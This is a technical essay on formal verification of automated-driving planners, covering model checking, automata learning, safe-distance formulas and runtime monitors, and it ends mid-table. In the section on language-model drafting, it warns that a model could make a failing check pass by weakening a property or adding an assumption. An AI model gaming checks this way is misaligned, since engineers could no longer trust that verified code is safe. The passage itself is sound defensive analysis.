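In the first counterexample, the car ahead starts to leave the lane while another car, further ahead, brakes hard. The planner takes into account only the nearer car, which is speeding up and moving away, so it accelerates and hits the braking car one step later. Recording two cars ahead, or any other fixed number, would not fully solve the problem, because all of them could move aside and reveal a stationary car further ahead. König and colleagues conclude that the following distance must allow for the worst case.

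In the second counterexample, two cars merge into the same lane. The middle lane is empty, so the automated car indicates for two steps and then starts to cross into it. Meanwhile, a car from the far lane also begins to move into the middle lane. The planner doesn't check beyond the neighbouring lane, so the automated car continues and the two collide. The planner could avoid this by monitoring cars that are between the neighbouring lane and the one beyond, or by cancelling its manoeuvre more flexibly.

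König and colleagues replayed both crashes in simulation with the full driving software and confirmed that the faults were real. They acknowledge that ordinary testing could also have found the faults, but estimate that it would have taken considerably more effort.

### Run times and what they measure

The team wanted results within about two minutes for a check on every code change and about four hours for a nightly check. A release check could take five days or more. The average times below come from runs on several versions of the planner and the environment, and some are estimates.

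| Other cars | Bounded check | Unbounded check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute or less | About 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | About 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 5 | About 5 minutes | not listed |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | not listed |

Bounded checks were therefore fast enough for everyday development. The unbounded figures for three and four cars are less reliable because they come from only two runs and one run, respectively. They also exclude runs that never finished, and earlier attempts with three or four cars often ran for days or weeks. Small changes to the planner or the environment could double or triple the running time.

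The table shows how long nuXmv took to find a crash, which was 5.7 days with four other cars. König and colleagues expected a counterexample in every run because this planner violated the property. A proof for a corrected planner could take more or less time. König and colleagues did prove the property for a simplified planner of about 100 lines, after fixing the same two faults in it. These results are good evidence that the toolchain can find faults in industrial code, but much weaker evidence that it can prove such code correct.

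The model checker also kept returning essentially the same counterexample until somebody fixed the fault, so to find both faults in the same version of the planner, the team had to forbid the automated car from changing lanes in one of the checks.

### Why a counterexample is easier to trust than a proof

If a simplified environment allows traffic that could never occur, the model checker may report a crash that could not happen. If it leaves out traffic that does occur, the checker may prove a property that fails on the road. The first error is easier to discover, because an engineer can replay the reported crash with the full software. An engineer can't check a proof this way, because it covers too many runs to replay.

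König and colleagues therefore tried to err on the side of making the environment too hostile, but did not investigate how far they had succeeded. A proof in their model would not cover a bend, a sensor that misses a motorcycle, or a driver who cuts in too close for braking to help. The model also simplifies time into one-second steps. A car approaching at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres between steps, so a brief overlap might go unnoticed. König and colleagues leave open how short the steps would need to be for a proof to count as evidence that the real system is free of errors.

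Some tools use only the more dependable half of this method. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, describes a tool that uses a model checker to generate test scenarios for driving software with learned components. An engineer describes the kinds of traffic situation to cover. For each combination, the tool uses the model checker to try to prove that the combination cannot occur, and a counterexample is a sequence of events in which it does. The tool fills in details such as the exact time of day and runs the scenario in a driving simulator. A monitor then checks whether the car behaved safely and whether the intended situation arose.

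The model of the car can be rough, because the simulated run determines whether the car behaved safely. If the car behaves safely but the intended situation never arises, the model may need refining. The approach suits planners that the Bosch and Cariad toolchain cannot practically translate, including most that are based on machine learning. However, its tests prove nothing about scenarios that nobody ran.

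### Learning a state machine from the software

Engineers can also obtain a model without reading or translating the code. In active automata learning, a program called the learner sends inputs to the software and builds a state machine that explains the outputs. The best-known algorithm, L*, works roughly as follows:

1. Send short sequences of inputs, resetting the software before each one, and record the outputs in a table.
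2. Treat two sequences as leading to the same state if the software has responded identically to every continuation tried so far, and build a machine from these states.
3. Look for a sequence to which the machine and the software respond differently.
4. If there is one, add it to the table and repeat from step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the learner can observe only the two stored values of the lane-change machine, i and d. The learner requests left, and the car indicates left. It repeats the request with the gap clear, and the car steers left. One step later the outputs are the same, and one step after that both return to None. Because the same pair of outputs led once to no change and once to a reset, the learner cannot represent it with a single state. It creates two, which correspond to Changing and Finished. For the repaired machine, the learner ends with seven states, one for each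 reachable combination.

*Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) explains that L* finds the smallest correct machine with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. This guarantee requires a reliable answer in step 3, which is rarely available for real software. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) approximates the answer with random sequences of inputs, but random tests can easily miss rare behaviour. The lane-change machine has six possible inputs at each step, so a random test of eight inputs would have a one in 6^8 (about 1.7 million) chance of triggering a fault that appears only after one particular sequence of eight.

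*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* applies L* to a simulated human driver, with inputs such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead, to learn a model of part of the environment for use in synthesis. Learning could therefore also help with environment models, which people usually write by hand. However, the learned model here can be no more realistic than the simulated driver.

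*Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) applies model learning to driving software, again using Zenuity's lane-change module. Selvaraj tried both L* and the Modular Plant Learner, which builds a model out of smaller modules. Somebody still had to choose an abstraction of the code and build an interface through which the learner could interact with it. Selvaraj describes the result as a proof of concept. It shows that learning is feasible for one real driving module, but gives little evidence of how well it would work for a complete planner.

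A learned model describes what the software does, including its faults, so a model checker can look for those faults. Developers can run the learner again after each change to the software and compare the new model with the old one. For example, if a programmer removed the condition that the request must match the indicator, the new model would have 11 states instead of seven, provided that the learner tried a change of sides while the car was waiting.

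### Learning from recorded runs

Active learning requires resetting the software and steering it into different states, which can be slow or impossible when the system is connected to physical equipment. Passive learning uses recorded runs instead. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) presents a passive learning tool, MELA, and tests it on an aerospace autopilot and a commercial system that detects attacks on computer networks.

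Both systems have numerical inputs, but the learning algorithm needs a small set of symbols. MELA trains decision trees to find the values at which the system's state tends to change. For the network system, it divided the number of data flows into three ranges: below 454, 454 to 3,500, and above 3,500. For a car, the same method might show that the planner starts to change lanes at gaps of about 30 metres.

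MELA next arranges the recorded runs in a tree, with one branch for each distinct history, and merges compatible states to obtain a compact machine. It tests the machine on new runs and collects more data if the accuracy is too low. On average, machines built with the automatic intervals had 49% fewer states and transitions and 42% higher accuracy than those built with intervals chosen by experts. These averages come from only two systems and may not carry over to a driving planner.

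Merging states can create behaviour that the system never showed. If the model checker finds a violation, MELA checks whether the unmerged tree also contains it. If so, the violation comes from recorded runs and not from the merging. When a property holds, no comparable check covers situations missing from the recordings. MELA also discards runs that still contradict each other after refining the intervals. These were only 0.1% of the runs in the two case studies, but in a safety-critical system an engineer should look at them, since a rare contradiction might be a serious fault rather than noise.

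MELA also includes a check that is useful for any model, learned or not. A property such as "whenever the car is in Finished, i equals d" holds trivially if the car never reaches Finished. MELA therefore uses the model checker to test whether the condition after "whenever" can ever occur, and reports the property as vacuously satisfied if that condition cannot occur.

### Machines, code and proofs drafted by language models

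Language models can draft state machines, code and proofs much faster than people can. An engineer can connect a language model to a model checker, return each counterexample to it and ask for a corrected draft until one passes, so even a language model that often makes mistakes can be useful. For the lane change, a draft that stored the request at two different moments would fail within three steps, and the counterexample would show how.

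Proofs are probably the safest part to delegate to a language model, because finding an inductive invariant can take considerable skill but checking one is routine. If the language model proposes that i equals d in both Changing and Finished, software can test whether this holds at the start and whether every step preserves it. A wrong proposal fails the test and wastes only some computing time. The same applies to the intermediate contracts that made SPARK laborious in the Zenuity comparison, as long as the overall requirement stays fixed.

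The checker offers no such protection when the specification itself is wrong. Suppose a language model drafts these rules for Waiting and leaves the rest of the repaired machine as it was:

| From | Guard | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | r = i | set d to r | Changing |
| Waiting | r ≠ i | set i to None | Idle |

The guards cover every input without conflict. The car always moves to the side it indicated and to the side requested, and it abandons the change if the request disappears before it commits. The draft therefore passes the coverage and conflict tests, both lane-change properties and the withdrawal rule. It also steers into the next lane without checking for a gap, because none of those properties mentions g. The specification needs another one:

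□((state = Waiting ∧ ○(state = Changing)) → g).

A human programmer would be unlikely to forget the gap, so the omission in the specification might never have mattered. It matters more when a program produces many drafts and keeps the first one that satisfies the specified properties, because nothing else then rules out a bad draft.

Having a language model write the properties as well does not solve this, because it can get them wrong, as it did with some of the traffic rules Zin and colleagues tested. If the same model drafts the machine and the properties, it may leave the gap out of both. It could also make a failing check pass by weakening a property or adding an assumption that the gap is always clear. People should therefore approve the properties and the environment model separately, and the drafting program should not be able to change either.

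Engineers can test the properties by removing one condition at a time from a version of the machine they trust and running the model checker again. In the repaired lane-change machine, allowing the car to commit when the request differs from the indicator violates the first property, so the specification covers that condition. Removing g violates none of the original properties, so engineers can find this gap before they rely on those properties to accept a draft.

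## Adding time, motion and safe distance

A rule that the car may change lane only when g is true protects people only if g is true only when the gap is clear. So far g has been a single true-or-false input, and every proof has assumed it is correct. Whether a gap of 50 metres is clear depends on how fast the cars are going, how soon each driver reacts and how hard each car can brake, but the lane-change machine includes none of these. It doesn't represent time either, so although Changing comes after Waiting, the car might have indicated for a tenth of a second or for a minute.

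### Clocks

A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks, which are variables that all increase at the same rate as time passes. A transition can reset a clock to zero, and a guard can compare a clock with a constant. A state can also have an invariant, a condition that must stay true while the machine is in that state. A guard only permits a transition, whereas an invariant forces the machine to leave before time runs out. With one clock, x, the lane change could have these limits:

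| Where | Condition or action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idle to Waiting | reset x | Timing starts when the indicator goes on |
| Waiting to Changing | guard x ≥ 3, then reset x | The car indicates for at least 3 seconds |
| Waiting | invariant x ≤ 20 | The car commits or gives up within 20 seconds |
| Changing to Finished | guard x ≥ 2 | Crossing takes at least 2 seconds |
| Changing | invariant x ≤ 6 | Crossing takes at most 6 seconds |

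The designer also needs a transition from Waiting to Idle at x = 20. Without it, a car that never found a gap could neither stay in Waiting nor leave, and the model would stop.

A clock has infinitely many possible values, but *A Theory of Timed Automata* (Rajeev Alur and David Dill, 1994) showed that a model checker can sort them into finitely many groups. If guards and invariants compare the clock x only with whole numbers up to 20, then 4.2 and 4.7 satisfy the same ones and belong to the same group. There are 42 groups: the 21 whole numbers from 0 to 20, the 20 intervals between them, and everything above 20. With several clocks, the grouping also depends on which clock will reach its next whole number first. A program can always search all the groups to determine whether a given state is reachable, so reachability is decidable for timed automata. However, the number of groups grows exponentially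 with the number of clocks.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) models two rules of the British Highway Code as timed automata. Rule 171 requires a driver to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. Its automaton has states for being away from the junction, being at it, looking for a gap and being on the junction. A clock makes the stop and the check take between t1 and t2 seconds. The guards use a spatial logic with formulas that describe how the road ahead divides into stretches. The formula for a safe gap requires the car's own space, then free road before the junction, then free space on the junction at least as large as a quantity called size.

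Alves and Schwammberger gave no numerical values for size, t1 or t2, noting that the right size depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. They also left actions such as stopping abstract, so the automaton makes time pass at the line but has no speed that must fall to zero. They planned to run several rules in parallel in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, to find conflicts such as a red light with a green arrow beside it. Their work shows how to write such rules down, but they had not yet run these checks, so it doesn't show how much effort it takes to check them.

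### Equations of motion

A hybrid automaton adds motion by giving each state equations for how its variables change over time. A clock is the simplest case, with the equation x′ = 1. Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, model a driverless wheel loader on a construction site with four states: idle, accelerating, moving at constant speed and decelerating. While the loader accelerates, its speed v follows

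v′ = (F − kM)/M,

where F is the driving force, M the loader's mass and k a friction coefficient. At its maximum speed it switches to the constant state, where v′ = 0, and a brake signal switches it to decelerating.

No program can decide reachability for every hybrid automaton. Unlike clocks, which all run at the same rate, hybrid variables can run at different rates. A variable that rises twice as fast as another gains twice as much in the same time, so a designer can build an automaton that doubles and halves numbers. Such an automaton can store a counter of any size n in one variable as 1/2ⁿ, and two counters are enough to imitate any computer program. A method that always decided reachability would therefore decide whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

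This result concerns hybrid automata in general. Some restricted kinds are decidable, and a tool may find the answer for a particular model even though no method can do so for every model. Engineers can also calculate a region that is guaranteed to contain every reachable position, prove a formula by hand with a theorem prover, or sample simulated runs. Gu and colleagues propose planning routes around fixed obstacles on a grid, which a tool could search completely. For moving obstacles they use equations of motion, and their tool can only estimate probabilities from simulated runs.

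The lane change can be specified without a full hybrid model, because the state machine only needs to check whether the gap is long enough, which it can do with a formula.

### The safe following distance, term by term

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The first rule is not to hit someone from behind. Suppose a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f in the same lane. In the worst case the rules allow for, the front car brakes at its maximum rate, b_max. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate, a_max, throughout its response time, ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b_min until it stops.

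1. During the response time the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + a_max ρ.
2. While braking it travels another (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min).
3. The front car travels v_f² / (2 b_max) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much more room.

The safe distance is the first two terms minus the third, or zero if the result is negative:

d(v_r, v_f) = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)).

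With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a_max = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the terms are:

| | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 10.4 m | 21.5 m |
| Rear car's speed when it starts to brake | 21.5 m/s | 23 m/s |
| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 m | 66.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe distance | 43.2 m | 62.6 m |

The extra half second adds more than 19 metres. About 11 come from the longer response and 8 from the higher speed when braking starts.

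The formula compares only where the cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this depends on b_min being smaller than b_max. Under this condition, once the rear car is faster than the front car, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, the gap could close partway through the braking and open again.

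RSS turns the safe distance into a driving rule, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has time ρ to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Every dangerous period starts from a safe distance, so it ends without a collision, and by induction the whole trip is free of collisions. The car works out its response to each other vehicle separately and applies the strictest limit. A planner that did this for every vehicle ahead in its lane should avoid the first crash that König and colleagues found in Bosch's planner, which considered only the nearest one.

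In 2022 Hasuo wrote that the existing proofs of RSS rules were mathematical but not machine-checked, and therefore open to human error. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used RSS as a case study for formal verification. Rizaldi proved a safe-distance checker correct in the theorem prover Isabelle. The checker replaces each real number with an interval that contains it, so that a rounding error cannot make it accept a gap that is too short.

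### Replacing g

A car that changes lane becomes the rear car for the vehicle ahead in the new lane and the front car for the vehicle behind. If v is its own speed, and v_a and v_b are the speeds of the vehicles ahead and behind, the input becomes

g = (gap ahead > d(v, v_a)) ∧ (gap behind > d(v_b, v)).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameter values for automated cars and human drivers. Suppose the automated car responds in 0.5 seconds and the driver behind in 1 second. If all three vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, the automated car needs 43.2 metres ahead and 62.6 metres behind, so the space between the other two vehicles must exceed 105.8 metres plus the car's own length. If the vehicle behind is travelling at 30 m/s, the automated car needs 142.6 metres behind it.

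The lane-change machine stays the same, with seven reachable combinations, and its proofs still hold because g is still either true or false. A separate proof about moving cars now establishes what is guaranteed when g is true. The model checker therefore doesn't have to deal with the continuous mathematics, which it would handle poorly.

However, the machine reads g when the car commits, and the crossing then takes several seconds. A vehicle travelling 10 m/s faster closes 30 metres in three seconds. The specifier therefore has to apply the formula to the predicted gaps at the moment the car enters the lane, or add a transition that lets the car turn back before it reaches the line.

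### Who chooses the numbers

The theorem holds for any values with b_min below b_max, but the safe distance depends heavily on which values are chosen. Hasuo quotes one set from a car-following study (0.3 seconds, then 2, 4 and 8 m/s²), which gives 34.1 metres for two cars at 20 m/s. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.6 seconds and 5, 6 and 8 m/s², which gives 32.0 metres. It sets b_min to 6 m/s² so that the distances roughly match the German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading. A company could therefore choose values that roughly halve the 62.6 metres and still truthfully say that it had proved its following distance safe.

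Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the parameters involve a trade-off and argue that regulators should set them. A higher b_max accounts for harder braking by the front car but makes the rear car more defensive. In the extreme case, the rear car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, so at 20 m/s with a 1-second response time it must keep a distance of 87.6 metres.

IEEE standard 2846, published in 2022, addresses part of the problem. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard gives a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, which developers of safety models must consider. One question behind it is whether a car should allow for someone suddenly jumping into the road. IEEE added lane changes and more types of road user in a 2025 amendment. A companion document from IEEE (2024) describes ways to find values for the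 assumptions in a given scenario and to validate them. A shared list makes it harder for a developer to leave out an inconvenient assumption, but how much risk a number such as b_max may leave is still a policy decision.

### Timid cars and unreasonable drivers

With cautious values, a car travelling at 72 km/h in dense traffic may never change lane, because it waits for a space of more than 105 metres. Other drivers will also move into the space it keeps in front of it. Ordinary drivers evidently accept smaller margins than the worst case requires. Reimann and colleagues used fairly short distances and still found 99,656 pairs of cars in recordings of German motorways that came closer than RSS allows at some point.

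Researchers have since tried to make the rules less restrictive. Hasuo describes a version by de Iaco and colleagues in which the car may swerve as well as brake, which lets it follow safely at a shorter distance, though presumably only where there is room to swerve. Another version, RSS+, adjusts the balance between safety and other goals in advance. Hasuo also suggests taking signals into account, since other drivers' duties change once a car has its indicator on.

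Another objection is that the guarantee depends on other road users. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) makes the general point that the proof needs constraints on all traffic participants. If the front car hits a fallen load and stops dead, it does not travel its 25 metres, and a car following at 62.6 metres may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that absolute safety is impossible. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it, and a car that avoided all such situations could not drive at all. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. That is a fair reply to the demand for a guarantee of no crashes, but it changes what the theorem guarantees, because a car can satisfy RSS perfectly and still crash often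 if the drivers around it don't.

The proof also assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct. Errors with a known limit are easy to allow for. If the measured gap could be 2 metres too long and the front car could be 0.5 m/s slower than measured, the safe distance increases from 62.6 to 65.9 metres. Hasuo cites work that makes RSS rules tolerant of such errors. A larger margin doesn't help if perception misses a motorcycle, because the car then has no gap to compare with the formula.

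Each RSS rule covers one kind of situation and needs its own proof. Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take enormous effort but thinks it worthwhile, because a proved rule does not need to be proved again and even an incomplete set is useful for deciding when a simple fallback controller should take over. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) develops this use.

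### Twenty-four ways for traffic to become dangerous

The formula for g cuts all possible distances and speeds into two cases. To describe a whole traffic situation, engineers need more cases, and one way to get them is to classify what the vehicles are doing. ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving, does this for traffic disturbances on motorways:

- The road is a main carriageway, a merging zone or an exit zone.
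- The car keeps its lane or changes lane.
- Another vehicle cuts in, cuts out, approaches too fast from behind or drives too slowly in front.

These choices make 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios, which Reimann and colleagues wrote in signal temporal logic. Each formula requires a short period of safety, then the scenario's manoeuvres, then danger. Danger means that the distance along the road and the distance to the side are both shorter than RSS allows. An earlier, looser definition matched vehicles too far apart to affect each other. The team noticed this problem when a tool generated an example run that satisfied that definition.

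They tested seven of the formulas on the motorway recordings, leaving out the one with three vehicles and all those for merging and exit zones. In 32,398 recorded encounters, danger arose after at least 0.6 seconds of safety. The formulas that closely followed the standard's wording matched 74.2% of these encounters. One reason the rest did not match was that the standard defines acceleration and deceleration by the difference in speed between the two vehicles. When they also counted a vehicle that was actually speeding up or slowing down, the share rose to 93.5%, and with looser rules about which vehicle was ahead it reached 96.1%. The evaluation took about two hours on a laptop.

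This is good evidence that the standard's categories cover most two-car disturbances on a main carriageway, once the wording is relaxed. It is weaker evidence that the formulas pick out the encounters that matter, because they use the same definition of danger that was used to select the encounters. The reported precision of 100% follows from that choice. Other definitions give very different counts. The formulas found 9,364 cut-ins in the recordings, whereas an earlier study found 144 when it counted only those with less than four seconds to a collision. Because the method checks recordings, it can find dangerous encounters for engineers to turn into tests, but it cannot prove that a planner will handle them.

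### Traffic on a grid

Dividing the road itself into cells makes an exhaustive search possible. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, combine the usual temporal operators with four that look one cell ahead, behind, left or right, and with names for individual vehicles. ("Hybrid" here refers to these names and not to equations of motion.) The formula

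□ @SV ¬POV

requires that, at every step, the cell containing the car (SV) does not contain the other vehicle (POV). Another operator stores a position, so a formula can compare where a car is now with where it was one step earlier, which linear temporal logic cannot do.

Their software searches for runs that satisfy a formula, which engineers can use as test cases or as rough plans for a controller to follow. On a grid of w × h cells with m vehicles, the number of runs of up to n steps is

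(wh)^m + (wh)^(2m) + … + (wh)^(nm).

Two cars in a single lane of 18 cells have about 34 million possible three-step runs, most of them unrealistic because a car can jump to any cell. If each car can only stay where it is or move one cell forward, at most 6,804 runs remain. Tulcan and colleagues built this restriction into the search and tested it on following, crossing a junction, overtaking and joining a line of vehicles. The unrestricted search exceeded a ten-minute limit on the larger cases, while the restricted search performed much better. The cases were still tiny. For example, the overtaking road was four cells long and two lanes wide, and the longest run had five steps.

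A coarse grid can also miss collisions. Two cars that meet head-on in neighbouring cells can swap places in one step without ever sharing a cell, so the formula above holds even though they have collided. An overtaking car in the tests moves two cells per step, and a search that checks only the cell where it lands would miss a vehicle in the cell it crossed. The one-second steps of Bosch's environment model carry the same risk. A safer method marks every cell that a vehicle could touch during the step. This may report collisions that could not happen, but it doesn't overlook real ones.

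The grid also does not model braking. Its test for safe following allows a car travelling at any speed to be in the cell directly behind another. The specifier could require an empty cell between them and make each cell at least 62.6 metres long, which guarantees the RSS distance at 20 m/s with a 1-second response. But the lane of 18 cells would then be more than a kilometre long, and the model could not represent ordinary dense traffic. Cells of 5 metres would make that possible, but the same stretch would need about 225 cells in each lane, and two cars would have some 50,000 possible arrangements.

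## Supervising learned driving software

Model checking needs a planner with states, or code that software can translate into states. An end-to-end driving network has neither in a useful form. It turns camera images into a path or a steering command using numerical weights set by training, and none of those weights stands for "waiting for a gap". If the car moves over while a motorcycle is alongside, an engineer can't look up which state it was in, find the faulty guard and add a row to a table. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous-vehicle research at the chipmaker NVIDIA, says in a company announcement that systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers check the parts and then combine the results.

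Rules about inputs and outputs, such as the withdrawal rule for the lane change, still apply to such a car. But an engineer can no longer prove that the car obeys them by searching the planner's states, so the explicit rules have to go outside the network.

### What developers keep around their networks

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that is trained as a single system, from sensor input to trajectories, but also outputs structured information such as objects and the layout of the road. A separate onboard layer uses such information to check the trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer applies physical limits and traffic law, and that it is an AI system too. Even if the limits are explicit, a proof about them would not cover what the layer has learned.

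NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network alongside a second complete driving system, which it calls a safety-certified perception and planning stack. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that an evaluator returns control to the simpler, rules-based system when confidence in the learned one is low. The first car to use the software, a Mercedes-Benz, offers "Level 2++" driving, an industry label for assistance that a person must still supervise.

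Tesla relies far more on the network. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes one continuously trained network that joins perception, planning and control, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The blog qwagrox quotes him as acknowledging that this is "by no means the consensus approach". The British company Wayve also builds end-to-end systems, but its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data alone won't remove hallucinations and that the architecture must also be functionally safe. Wayve's investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan expected robotaxi trials with Uber in 2026 and consumer cars from 2027.

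So at least two leading developers still put explicit rules around their learned planners. The evidence is the companies' own product descriptions, which don't list the rules or specify whether the software has modes, such as "pulling over", that an assessor could inspect.

### A state machine above the network

The arrangement closest to a conventional planner keeps the state machine and gives the network only the driving. With the lane-change machine it would work like this:

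1. The machine waits until the request matches the indicator and the gap is clear, then sets d to Left and enters Changing.
2. It sends the network the command "move to the left lane".
3. The network turns each new set of camera images into a path that carries out the command.
4. When the whole car is in the left lane, the machine enters Finished. If that takes too long, it commands a return to the old lane or a stop.

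The proofs about the original transitions still hold, but they now apply to the machine's commands. If the network's path drifts left while the command is "stay in lane", the car breaks the rule even though the machine never enters a wrong state. The specifier therefore needs another property, which requires the path to stay inside the current lane unless d names the side it crosses to, and a program that checks each path against this property. The new transitions for a failed manoeuvre need checking too.

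The drawback is that somebody has to list the manoeuvres. Elluswamy's examples of what a network can learn include driving round a puddle and briefly using an empty oncoming lane. If the state machine had no command for one of these manoeuvres, the car could not perform it, even if the network could do it well.

### A network proposes and a checker decides

*SanDRA* gives the learned part more freedom. A language model chooses the manoeuvre, and a program tests the choice before the car acts on it:

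1. Software describes the road, the car's motion and the surrounding traffic in template sentences.
2. The language model returns three pairs of actions, best first. Each pair combines keeping speed, accelerating, decelerating or stopping with staying in lane or moving left or right.
3. Software translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate and stay in lane" becomes □(a > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ □(in current lane), while "move left" becomes ◇□(in left lane), which requires the car to get there and remain.
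4. The checker can add formal traffic rules. It then calculates, step by step, the set of states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles.
5. If that set becomes empty, the checker rejects the pair and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, which ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely.

The calculation in step 4 is a form of reachability analysis. Computing the exact reachable set is generally infeasible, so the checker uses a set that is slightly too large. If this set is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible, but it may also be impossible when the set is not empty. A trajectory planner still has to find a path inside the set, and it may fail, which is one reason to have the fail-safe plan ready.

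In one test, a car approached a German junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o, first proposed accelerating into the right lane. This failed because the vehicle ahead filled all the remaining space, leaving the reachable set empty after 2.4 seconds. The second proposal, moving right at a steady speed, also failed. The checker accepted the third, slowing down in lane. With added rules on safe distance, needless hard braking and speed limits, the third proposal failed too, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking hard. The car then braked to a standstill under the fail-safe plan.

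The researchers then ran a motorway simulation with three levels of traffic and 10 starting situations per level, repeating each situation three times. They compared the system with DiLu, an earlier driver based on a language model. The checker predicted other vehicles' movements using either their most likely path or every position they could reach.

| System | Runs without a collision, by traffic setting | Steps under the fail-safe action | Distance in the lightest traffic |
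|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | none | 117 m |
| SanDRA, most likely paths | 83%, 73%, 83% | about 7% | 114 m |
| SanDRA, most likely paths and traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | about 25% | 84 m |
| SanDRA, all reachable positions | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4–8% | 114 m |
| SanDRA, all reachable positions and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | about 26% | 86 m |

Predicting every position that other vehicles could reach prevented all collisions and barely reduced the distance travelled. Adding the traffic rules made the car brake far more, partly because many runs began with it too close to the vehicle ahead. Even with the extra braking, it satisfied all the rules in only about 20 of the 30 steps. Each run lasted six seconds, so the results provide little evidence about crash rates over real journeys. The argument for safety depends on the calculation, which assumes that perception reports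 every vehicle and that none moves outside its predicted positions.

The checker took 0.03 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 111 metres, and a small model running locally took 0.7 seconds. Testing all 12 combinations of actions was faster than waiting for either model. The language model therefore contributes by choosing the best of the safe manoeuvres, while the checker ensures that they are safe.

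### The simplex arrangement

A checker can also transfer all of the driving from the network to another controller. In the simplex arrangement, a complex controller drives most of the time, a simple verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models this arrangement for a car that must pull over and stop at a given point on the shoulder.

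For the last stage, when the car is already on the shoulder, the simple controller can succeed as long as

distance left ≥ v² / (2 b_min),

where v is the speed and b_min is comfortable braking. If the decision module waited until this condition failed, the simple controller would take over with too little room. Instead it asks, in every cycle, whether the condition would still hold if the complex controller accelerated as hard as possible for two cycles. If so, the complex controller may continue. If not, it finishes the current cycle and the simple controller takes over. The module looks two cycles ahead because the complex controller drives for the rest of this cycle and, if it stays in charge, for all of the next.

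A car travelling at 10 m/s with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop. If its maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², it could cover 2.1 metres in two cycles of 0.1 seconds and reach 10.6 m/s, from which it would need another 14 metres to stop. The decision module therefore takes control from the network once less than 16.1 metres remain. With cycles of half a second, the threshold is 32.6 metres, so a slower module takes control much earlier.

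In an earlier stage, when the car moves onto the shoulder, the condition also includes a safe following distance. The researchers built each model in three steps: first the car's motion, then the two controllers and the switching, then the simple controller's manoeuvres. They found the two-cycle condition while trying to complete a proof. The complex controller may do anything within the car's physical limits and the speed limit, so the proof doesn't depend on how that controller works and would still hold if it were a neural network.

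The proof does assume that other vehicles drive at constant speed, which is much less cautious than the worst-case braking assumed in the safe-distance formula. The team also had to complete every proof by hand because the tool's automatic provers handled real numbers poorly. NVIDIA's arrangement resembles simplex, but Huang describes a switch that depends on the network's confidence. A network can be confident and wrong, so relying on such a switch requires evidence that confidence drops before danger arises. The braking condition requires only correct measurements of distance and speed.

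### Building a runtime monitor

A decision module is one kind of runtime monitor, a program that checks a property while the car drives. Engineers can generate many monitors automatically from temporal formulas. The withdrawal rule,

□((r = None ∧ d = None) → ○(i = None ∧ d = None)),

compares each step with the one before, so its monitor has to remember a single fact: whether the condition on the left held last time. Three states are enough.

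| Monitor state | Signals at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
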